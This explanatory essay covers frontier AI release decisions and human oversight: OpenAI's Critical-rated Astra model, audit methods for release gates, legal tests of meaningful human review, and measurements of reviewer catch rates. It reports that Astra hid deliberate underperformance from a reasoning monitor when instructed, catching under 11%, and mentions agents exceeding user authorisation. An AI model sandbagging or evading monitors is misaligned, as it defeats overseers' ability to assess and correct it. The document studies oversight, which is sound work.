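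In response to the finding about Astra, OpenAI also paused any internal work with the model that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. If the monitoring system raises its most serious alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is unusually specific because it settles in advance what staff should do if they are unsure.

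The framework has a much broader rule for Critical models, under which OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work on Astra under the stricter controls instead of stopping all work.

Whether this broke the rule depends on two questions that the framework does not answer. The first is whether a model that might be Critical counts as Critical. If it does not, the rule never had time to take effect, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced Astra's Critical rating and the company's confidence in the safeguards at the same time. The second is what counts as specifying a standard. OpenAI could say it specified one when it introduced the new controls, but then it would have written the standard while preparing to release the first model that had to meet it.

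In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August 2026, it had already built Astra but was still planning the update. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that a rewrite was under way.

### Who judged Astra's safeguards sufficient

The Astra system card describes the approval in one sentence, which states that an internal Safeguards Report "informed our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The sentence does not name anyone or indicate whether the group disagreed about anything. OpenAI used the same wording three weeks later for two less capable models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so the wording does not show how difficult the Astra decision was.

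OpenAI keeps the full report private, partly because it could help attackers, and publishes a summary. Much of the evidence in the summary and the rest of the card is favorable:

- Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Four outside red-teaming companies looked for ways around the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious weakness.
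- In tests that tempted models to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a task, Astra never tried. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases.

OpenAI relies partly on software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test and hide it, the software caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

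This also matters for the threshold decisions, because OpenAI used low scores to rule out Critical biological ability. OpenAI had instructed Astra to hide things, and Astra concealed nothing in the same test when it knew only that its reasoning was monitored, so the result does not show that Astra hid anything without being told to.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute did not have time to finish testing whether Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent. OpenAI's framework did not require the company to wait for those tests.

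Somebody had to weigh the strong refusal results against the weaker monitoring. OpenAI does not publish how low a refusal rate or how much evasion would have stopped the launch, so an outsider can follow the argument for release but cannot tell how close the decision was.

The launch also created smaller decisions about access, because OpenAI offers approved security teams a less restricted version of Astra through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In one test of requests to write a demonstration attack, Astra completed 2.4% under the normal restrictions and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. The staff who approve applicants and those who wrote the criteria therefore strongly influence who can use the model's most dangerous abilities.

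### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Shortly before the Astra finding, OpenAI reorganised the people who assess these risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

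Despite its denial, OpenAI did not dispute the Financial Times's further report that senior staff in existing teams now handled the separate risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the Preparedness team for about five months, moved to work on AI that improves itself. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), OpenAI had advertised his old job as leading the technical strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework.

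Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model has reached a critical threshold, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. TNW overstates the formal role of a named team when it argues that the team used to own that decision. The reorganisation did not change who holds these responsibilities, but it could change the evidence they receive, because somebody has to design the tests, write the reports and notice when a problem in one area affects another.

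TNW also gives two arguments for the new arrangement, that specialists who work alongside the engineers may find problems sooner and that a central team's warnings can go unread. The Astra finding came about a week after the reported break-up, so the company could still identify a Critical model. OpenAI had not said who decided to slow down, and the timing alone does not show whether the reorganisation helped or hurt.

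### Two releases with limits the thresholds did not require

In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the US government's request. Its Preparedness Framework did not require this. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity, so the model needed sufficient safeguards before release. The framework lists gradual release to wider groups as one possible safeguard, so OpenAI could have chosen the same approach on its own. But the framework gives governments no power to approve or delay a launch, and it mentions the US government mainly as a source of advice.

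OpenAI's leadership kept formal authority, but much of the influence over this launch came from outside the company. The framework's four steps do not show the government's role in the launch.

Anthropic voluntarily limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities. The AI research threshold, the subject of Anthropic's staff survey, gave the company no reason to do so, and its new policy no longer tied fixed safeguards to thresholds.

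Both cases support giving people discretion, since a company that did only what its thresholds required might have released these models more widely. They also show its weakness, because a company that chooses to restrict a model can usually lift the restriction without having to show that it has met a published condition.

### Do the thresholds bind anyone?

The best argument for leaving the final decision to people is that nobody can write good rules for abilities that no model has yet shown. If OpenAI had fixed a pass mark on ExploitBench in 2025, it would have learned little from Astra's perfect score, because the model may have memorised some of the answers. A person can take that into account. A named decision-maker can also be held responsible for a bad launch, which is harder if everyone involved was only applying a formula.

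Accountability requires more than naming who decides. OpenAI's chief executive is responsible for both the company's commercial success and its safety. The chief executive or a designee appoints the advisers, can overrule them, and has the final say on changes to the framework after the advisers make a recommendation. The board can reverse a decision but does not have to approve a launch beforehand. The people in charge can decide which evidence matters most, as they did with the GPT-4o update.

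The Critical threshold obliged OpenAI to do more work and disclose more before launching Astra, but it did not determine whether the launch could go ahead. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, told the public that the model was Critical, and introduced new monitoring, which it estimates adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Some of this followed from the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI tied several of the strictest controls to Astra's rating.

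OpenAI could make the decision easier to check and still leave it to human judgment. It could publish the required score for each safeguard before testing starts, then explain any exception. It could also publish the advisory group's recommendation and state whether leadership followed it. The framework already requires OpenAI to record the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary.

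Outside testing would help only if the testers had enough time and their findings could delay a launch. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI supports giving public institutions a stronger role in evaluating models before release. Astra would have been a useful test of that idea, but OpenAI launched the model before the public institute evaluating it had finished.

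## Tracing decisions through records and legal tests

Readers of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra cannot tell who judged the safeguards sufficient or how close the decision was. An auditor with access to the company's internal records could probably find out both. The audit has four steps:

1. Copy out the public claim word for word, and decide in advance which records would support or contradict it.
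2. List every decision point, from choosing the tests to approving the launch.
3. For each decision point, note who set the rule or threshold, what they saw, what else they could have chosen, and who could have reversed the choice.
4. Check these answers against system logs, change histories and interviews.

An auditor who starts with the logs may test a weaker claim than the one the company made. *Record Sufficiency* describes how Zhao and colleagues check claims about AI agents, such as "a person approves every external email". They first specify the policy, the scope, the relevant records, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. They then decide whether the records support the claim, contradict it or cannot settle it.

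The list of decision points should begin well before launch. The same paper summarises work by Cobbe, Lee and Singh, who divide an automated decision process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and later investigation, and identify which records to keep at each stage. For a release gate, someone may have commissioned the tests months before the model existed.

### An invented release gate

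Suppose a company states on its website, "Every model must pass three automated safety tests before release." The company launches a model in March, and an auditor obtains the test results.

| Test | Limit in January | Result on 7 March | Limit at launch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to dangerous requests | 3% | 1.9% | 3% | Passed |
| Attack success rate in automated red-teaming | 5% | 6.2% | 7% | Passed under the new limit |
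| False reports of finished work | 2% | 3.4% | 2% | Failed, then waived |

The auditor then fills in the details of each decision.

| Decision | Who made it | What they saw | What else they could have chosen | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tests, January | Safety team lead | Results for the previous model | Adding a test of long conversations | Head of research |
| Raising the limit to 7%, 9 March | Evaluation manager | The 6.2% result | Keeping 5% and delaying the launch | Head of safety |
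| Waiving the third test, 11 March | Vice-president for product | A one-page summary | A delay or a smaller release | Chief executive |
| Approving the launch, 12 March | Release manager | A dashboard with three green marks | Nothing, under the written procedure | Chief executive |

The release manager's name is on the approval, but the procedure required approval once all three marks were green, and the dashboard showed green for waived tests as well as passed ones. This is a decision point because refusing to approve would have delayed the launch, but the manager had no discretion.

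The auditor changes one choice at a time to see which ones mattered. The model would have failed the second test if the limit had stayed at 5%, and the third without the waiver. The evaluation manager and the vice-president could therefore each have stopped the launch, unless someone had granted another waiver.

The limit went up two days after the model exceeded it, which looks bad for the evaluation manager. But the manager gave "new judge" as the reason in the change request, and the company did install a different judge on 2 March, according to a log. The manager said in an interview that the new judge counted 62 of 1,000 attacks as successful. Colleagues reread those 62 responses and found 14 harmless, which leaves 48 successes, or 4.8%, within the old limit.

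The auditor can check this explanation by asking for the reread responses and confirming that the labels date from before 9 March. Even if they do, the new 7% limit is looser than the old 5% limit, because a reported rate of 7% corresponds to a real rate of about 5.4% if 48 of every 62 reported successes are real. The colleagues also reread only the responses that the judge had counted as successes. If the judge missed three successes among the other 938, the true rate was 5.1%. Correcting the score and keeping the 5% limit would have been easier to defend.

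The website's claim is false because the model failed a test and the company released it anyway. "We run three automated safety tests before every release" would have been true but incomplete. To give a full account, the company would have to say that the model passed one test, passed another after staff raised the limit, and failed a third, which a vice-president waived. The audit does not show whether the launch was a mistake.

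### When a score counts as the decision

Courts face a similar problem when a company says that a person or another company made the decision. The leading European ruling is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case, from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

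The court had to decide whether the score fell under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the rule on solely automated decisions. The referring German court had found that a bank almost always refuses a consumer's loan application if the score is too low. The score therefore played "a determining role", and calculating it counted as a decision in itself.

The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score under the rules on such decisions, and the bank generally could not explain it because it lacked the information.

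The ruling does not specify how often a client must follow a score before the score becomes the decision. In its question, the German court had already assumed that clients draw "strongly" on the score. Frequent agreement does not prove that a bank's staff defer to the score, since they might study every file carefully and usually reach the same conclusion, so an auditor would need evidence of what the staff did.

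The court traced the decision from the bank back to the score. An audit should go further, to the people who chose the score's factors and those who decided what score was too low.

### What Uber's reviewers did

Uber used software to detect possible fraud by its drivers. The company said a specialised team then investigated, and two of the team's members had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted this explanation and found "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

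The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of four drivers in April 2023. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, explains that Uber had not shown how its staff influenced the three decisions. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted those drivers or let them give their side. TaxiPoint, a trade site, reports that the staff worked remotely in Krakow and that Uber had not made their qualifications clear. In the translation in Turner (2023), the court found the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

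The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, which made real human intervention plausible. An interview lets the driver mention information the software did not have, which can give the interviewer a reason to reach a different conclusion. It does not prove that the intervention was real, since the interviewer may already have decided.

The Dutch data protection authority looked at other steps in Uber's process and fined the company about €825 million in August 2026. The case began with a complaint to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to CNIL's statement, *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority found no human intervention when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, or when it temporarily or permanently deactivated them for low customer ratings.

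Uber told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It plans to appeal. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the case covers incidents from 2018 to 2022, and that Uber calls the fine disproportionate partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

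Uber and the regulator disagree about the facts of the permanent deactivations, and account logs should be able to settle that dispute. The temporary suspensions raise a different problem, because a careful review before permanent deactivation does not help a driver who has already lost income after software suspended the account. A company can therefore have real human review at the end of a process and still have made an automated decision earlier in it.

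The 2023 rulings also covered drivers' requests for information from Uber and another ride-hailing company, Ola. The court required the companies to disclose the factors behind automated decisions and their general weights, but accepted that trade secrets could justify withholding some details. It applied this requirement only to fully automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, objects that an algorithm can be crucial even if a person makes the final decision, and prefers the broader reading that Austria's regulator adopted in 2020. The narrow reading may also deny people the information they need to find out whether the human reviewer did anything.

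### Meaningful human involvement

EU guidance, as Metikoš summarises it, requires more than a symbolic review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a similar test to the UK's version of the GDPR. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (using software to assess or predict a person's characteristics or behaviour). The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify. The Act also allows more solely automated decisions than the EU does, provided people can obtain human intervention and contest the result.

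The UK regulator's guidance on AI, which predates the Act, helps explain the word. Under this guidance, reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation alongside other relevant factors and be able to go against it, rather than routinely applying it.

These laws protect individuals from decisions about them, so they do not govern whether a company may release a model. Their tests are still useful for the invented release gate. The release manager would fail them because the manager had no authority to refuse and no information beyond three green marks. The vice-president had the authority, but an auditor would want to know whether a one-page summary was enough to judge the failed test.

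### Classifying the person's role

Chiodo and colleagues offer a more formal way to describe such roles. They sort human-in-the-loop arrangements by the number of "real queries", the points where a person's answer can change which outputs are possible:

- **Trivial monitoring** has no real queries. The person can let the machine finish or stop it, but cannot change its answer. Mathematically, the machine computes a total function, with an output for every input that does not depend on the person.
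- **Endpoint action** has one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which the machine turns the problem into one question for the person.
- **Involved interaction** has more than one real query, with no fixed limit in advance. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the machine can use each answer to work out what to ask next.

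The release manager was doing trivial monitoring. The vice-president, who could choose between a full launch, a smaller one and a delay, was performing an endpoint action. If she had also been able to order more tests and use the results to decide what to test next, that would have been involved interaction.

The number of questions a system asks a person is a poor guide to that person's influence. Twenty yes-or-no questions can produce 2²⁰ combinations of answers, just over a million. A machine could in principle present all the combinations in one menu at the end, which would be an endpoint action, but nobody could use that menu. A company could also ask pointless questions or build a system that ignores the answers, so an auditor has to examine how the system uses the answers.

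Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction for safety because each real query reveals something about what the machine is doing. But they also find that easier-to-explain arrangements make responsibility harder to assign.

The classification covers people who take part while a system is running, not those who helped train or develop it. It can describe the release manager accurately but miss the person who chose the tests, so the auditor still needs the full list of decision points.

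### Why oversight fails

Chiodo and colleagues also group the ways these arrangements fail into five categories. In the release gate, they might look like this:

- The machine fails, as when the judge misses successful attacks.
- The workflow fails because the release manager has no power to refuse.
- The interface fails because the dashboard shows a waived test in green.
- The person fails, perhaps through tiredness or a lack of courage.
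- Outside circumstances interfere, such as a launch date that the company has promised to investors.

These categories help an auditor avoid blaming the last person who approved the decision. Chiodo and colleagues cite the idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a faulty system and the organisation keeps using it.

According to Chiodo and colleagues, Sterz and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for effective oversight. The overseer must understand the system well enough, have the self-control to act on their own judgment, have the power to intervene effectively, and share the goals of the oversight.

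Documents are most useful for checking the overseer's power. System permissions show whether the release manager could block a launch, and past cases show whether anyone has. Training records and screenshots give some evidence of what the manager understood. The manager's self-control and intentions are harder to check, although an auditor could look at how the company treated managers who had delayed earlier launches.

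Reviewers may also understand too little of an AI system to oversee it fully. Biber (2024) argues in *Between Humans and Machines* that people cannot examine a system's whole data-mining process or meaningfully validate its outputs, and may detect only obvious failures. If so, a company should say which errors it expects a reviewer to catch, rather than present the review as a check on everything.

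### Ten questions for a decision record

An audit is much easier if staff write a good record when they make a decision. *Record Sufficiency* calls a record sufficient if it is true and lets a reader explain the decision, know its limits, work through it again and challenge it. The paper derives ten questions from these four uses. The table gives possible answers for the invented waiver and shows how many of 25 real moderation records fully answered each question. These records are statements of reasons from the EU's moderation database, each from a different platform.

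| Question | Full answers in 25 real records | Possible answer for the waiver |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone claim, and who claimed it? | 7 | The product team said the model was ready |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | 0 | The model failed a test, but engineers disagreed about how serious the errors were |
| What material did the decider use? | 7 | A one-page summary of the results |
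| Who or what decided? | 25 | The vice-president for product |
| Which rule applied, and how? | 7 | The policy allows waivers for minor errors, and the vice-president judged these minor |
| What was the result, and where and how long does it apply? | 25 | A waiver for this model, for 60 days |
| What does the result not establish? | 0 | That the model passed the test |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | 1 | The error rate in real use stays below 4% |
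| Can someone repeat the decision? | 0 | They can repeat the test, but not the vice-president's judgment |
| Where, and on what grounds, can someone challenge it? | 0 | Safety staff can appeal to the chief executive if they find serious errors |

In 18 of the 25 records, the written explanation contained no reason why the item broke the rule, even though the database has a field for this. Under a stricter reading, which required a fact about the particular item, 24 records lacked a reason. In the one record that passed both readings, the platform's stated reason for removing a browser extension was that it requested two named permissions it did not use.

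The public database has no field for ways to contest a decision, so the zero for challenges doesn't rule out that affected users received that information directly. The evidence is also limited because most of the records came from one day and a language model graded them. The paper's author checked the grades without a second human coder and wrote the ten questions with their own existing record format in mind.

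Forms and automatic checks can require people to fill in a field without ensuring that the answer is useful. One platform wrote "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts behind its decision. Another admitted that it did not know when the user had created the content, and had entered the decision date instead so that it could upload the record.

Automatic checks also cannot detect a well-written false record. The paper takes an invented record of a disputed label, changes the dissenting vote to agreement and describes the decision as unanimous. The false version passed all four of its automatic checks. Only a separate source, such as the log of the original votes, would expose the change.

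An honest record of a bad decision is much more useful. In another invented example, a rule counted a change to a clinical trial as important only if it came after enrolment began. The system flagged a change as important even though it was made before the study started. The record of that decision also passed the automatic checks, but a reader could find the mistake by comparing the dates with the rule.

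### What the documents leave out

If the company's chief executive had phoned the evaluation manager on 8 March to say the launch date could not move, the change history would still contain only the manager's name and a technical reason. Interviews might reveal the call, especially if the auditor speaks to people separately and includes former staff, but the manager may be unwilling to mention it.

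People also change their records when they expect someone to read them. *Record Sufficiency* cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues. Most of those who said record-keeping had changed their organisation called the change positive, but some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

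Reasons written after a decision may be accurate, but a reader cannot easily tell them from excuses. US courts judge a government agency on the reasons it gave when it acted. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that an agency may later elaborate on those reasons but may not add new ones. An auditor could treat the evaluation manager's explanation the same way. The change request on 9 March gave "new judge" as the reason, so details about the 14 harmless responses elaborate on it. If the manager instead said in April that the old limit had always been too strict, that would be a new reason and deserve less weight.

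The paper's checks flag any record that staff created more than 24 hours after the decision, but they work only if the recorded date is genuine. A change history that the manager cannot edit is better evidence than a date the manager typed.

A company may have good reasons to redact details that would help an attacker or a competitor, but the same redactions could hide the most important part of a record, such as who asked for a waiver. It helps if someone independent sees the full version, and if the public version shows where material was removed and which conclusions depend on it. The company may still control publication, as Anthropic did when it kept the power to veto METR's review of its risk report.

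The hardest gap to detect is a record that the auditor never receives. *Record Sufficiency* reports that Zhao and colleagues show that records written only by the audited party cannot prove that nothing is missing. A log may be incomplete even if no one has tampered with it. The invented company could hand over every document about its three tests and leave out a fourth that the model failed badly.

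Auditors can reduce the risk that a company hides a failed test by using records the company does not write, such as a cloud provider's bills or an outside testing firm's emails. If the company reports three tests, but the bills suggest a fourth and the company refuses to provide its results, the auditor should report that the available records don't show whether the company hid a failure. Reporting only that no document showed a failure would let the company benefit from withholding the results.

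## Measuring whose choices change the outcome

The auditor of the hypothetical release gate could work through each choice on paper because there were only four. A system that makes thousands of similar decisions needs measurements. Companies usually have the approval rate (the share of a machine's proposals that people accept) and its counterpart, the override rate, but neither shows whether people rejected the right proposals.

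### What an approval rate leaves open

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%.

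Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions, 50 of them harmful, and users refuse 70. They may have caught all 50 harmful actions and refused 20 harmless ones. If they refused at random, they probably caught three or four. They could also have refused 70 harmless actions and approved every harmful one. The approval rate is 93% in all three cases.

A very high approval rate limits how many harmful actions users can have stopped. If 50 of 1,000 actions are harmful, users who approve 97% refuse only 30, so they let at least 20 harmful ones through. But this calculation requires knowing how many actions were harmful, which the approval rate doesn't measure. If only five were harmful, users could approve 97% and still refuse all five.

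The difference between 93% and 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions. The rate also covers only the prompts that users saw. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Turning off the prompts is one choice that may affect more actions than hundreds of clicks, but the approval rate does not include it.

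Users refuse much more often when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. This may be because a plan is easier to judge than a command, but users may also reject a plan because they want something different.

Commands can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not give them enough information. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for instance, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains.

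Developers who review an agent's code carefully may not check its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

Some regulators' guidance treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the machine too often. This encourages reviewers to reverse more decisions, whether or not those decisions were wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, because someone who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is probably not reviewing its work. This is a useful warning sign, but matching rates don't show that reviewers are catching the mistakes. If a machine makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and reviewers reverse 50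 decisions at random, they will correct two or three mistakes and create about 47 new ones.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A seeded test can estimate how often reviewers catch mistakes. If they catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%. If they catch 200 of 500, the interval narrows to about 36% to 44%.

In a test commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. They refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

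The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which may have made them more careful. They were also working in a test environment where mistakes could not damage their own projects, which may have had the opposite effect. Anthropic was using the results to argue for its own product. Even so, the gap between 143 and 937 is too large for small flaws in the study to explain.

The classifier is the basis of "auto mode", which Anthropic made the default for several types of Claude Code account in August 2026. It replaces the user's click with rules that Anthropic's staff wrote, including more than 20 default rules about what to block. Users can change these rules, but those who keep the defaults have given Anthropic much of the discretion they had, or at least could have used.

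The classifier also makes mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" some code, for example, has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users who read the approval prompt could judge better than the classifier whether they had agreed to the action.

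Experts also miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. They missed omissions about as often as false statements.

### When reviewers recognise the test

Airports have long used seeded tests, in which X-ray machines add images of guns, knives and bombs to scans of real luggage and record whether the security officer notices them. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

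For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 officers to rate 600 of these images from one European airport. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common when the machine projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%).

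Officers at the airport caught 88% of the projected weapons. If they caught every unrealistic image because it looked wrong, they must have caught about 82% of the others. The study did not measure how much the flaws helped, so their effect may be smaller. But an officer who learns to look for badly placed images could score well and still miss a real weapon.

Reviewers can also tell each other which items are tests. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes that online workers can collectively identify the test questions in a job and take more care over them. Planting new errors helps, as does basing them on real mistakes that someone found later.

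The choice of errors affects the scores even if nobody recognises them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Seven errors escaped all of them, and Litvak had created each of these by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. A test with more deletions would probably have produced lower scores, so whoever chooses the errors has some control over how good the reviewers appear.

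A seeded test should also measure false alarms, which Litvak's did not, because someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces. Some pairs showed two different people whom face recognition software had wrongly matched, and the volunteers correctly rejected roughly 80% to 90% of these. But they also failed to confirm a third of the pairs that did show the same person. If they had been able to overrule the software, they would have corrected many of its mistakes and added many of their own.

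### A software fault at a child-welfare hotline

Researchers can rarely plant errors in decisions about real people, because the errors could hurt someone. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) instead studied, after the fact, errors caused by a fault in a child-welfare system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

Call workers at the county's hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, using records of the family's contact with public services. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". A worker could then decide against investigating only with a supervisor's approval.

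Because of the fault, the software sometimes read information in the records as zero, so workers saw wrong scores for some families, though these were usually close to the correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done, using data up to December 2017.

The tool changed which reports the workers investigated. They still investigated about 45% of reports overall, but more of the highest-risk families and fewer of the others. They investigated 71% of the reports that met the criteria for the mandatory label, up from 58% before the tool arrived.

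The workers did not simply follow the displayed score, however. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. They investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label, but 57% of those that had the label by mistake.

The investigations gave some support to these choices. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

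This is good evidence that the wrong scores did not determine the decisions, but it does not prove that the workers noticed the errors. They heard the call and could look up the correct records, so they may have recognised a serious case without thinking about the score. They were also worse at resisting scores that were too high, and still investigated more than half of the families wrongly given the mandatory label.

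De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Someone who had always worked with the scores might not do as well.

### Can people do the oversight that policies expect?

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys 41 policies and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, others require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot reliably do what any of these policies needs them to do.

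People often defer to a machine when it is wrong. Police in London treated a live face recognition system's matches as correct about three times as often as they really were. People also overrule machines when they should not. US judges have often rejected recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its answer don't reliably help and can make people trust a wrong answer more.

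Green mentions the Allegheny study as evidence on the other side. The two can be reconciled, because Green objects to policies that assume oversight will work, and the Allegheny study shows that it worked fairly well in one office with experienced staff and good records. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their particular form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then to obtain public approval. A study like Allegheny's would be suitable evidence, although that one came after the county had adopted the tool.

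Later experiments also had mixed results. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

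University admissions staff were much less sensitive to a machine's score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 real applications to a selective US university. The researchers trained two models that were about equally accurate overall but gave 73% of applicants different scores on a 1-to-10 scale. For each application, staff saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

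When the models disagreed, showing staff the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval roughly −0.2 to 1.1). Lee and colleagues conclude that the staff's decisions were largely independent of the choice of model. That is probably right about large effects, but only about 4% of the applicants in this group were admitted, so small differences matter. The data are compatible with no effect, and also with the higher score improving an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

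Differences between the tasks could explain the results. The radiologists saw a specific answer to the question in front of them, while the admissions staff saw a rough score alongside essays and recommendation letters. The university did not use the score to accept or reject anyone automatically.

### Changing one component at a time

Lee and colleagues kept the applications and the staff the same and changed only the model. The same approach can be used on any part of a pipeline that someone can replace, such as the judge, the threshold, the policy text or the reviewer:

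1. Save a set of inputs and the outcome for each.
2. Run the unchanged pipeline again, to see how many outcomes change by chance.
3. Replace one component and keep everything else the same.
4. Count the inputs whose outcomes changed, in either direction.
5. Restore the original component and repeat the process with the next one.

The second step matters because AI models can give different answers to the same input. If 12 outcomes change when the process is repeated with the same judge, and 15 change with a new judge, the new judge has had little measurable effect. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on testing AI in public services, recommends running these repeats in the same period as the comparisons and keeping each model on the same version, so that a supplier's update does not look like an effect of the swap.

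Step four counts individual outcomes because totals can stay the same when those outcomes change. The two admissions models gave almost exactly the same average score, 5.48, but their results differed for most applicants.

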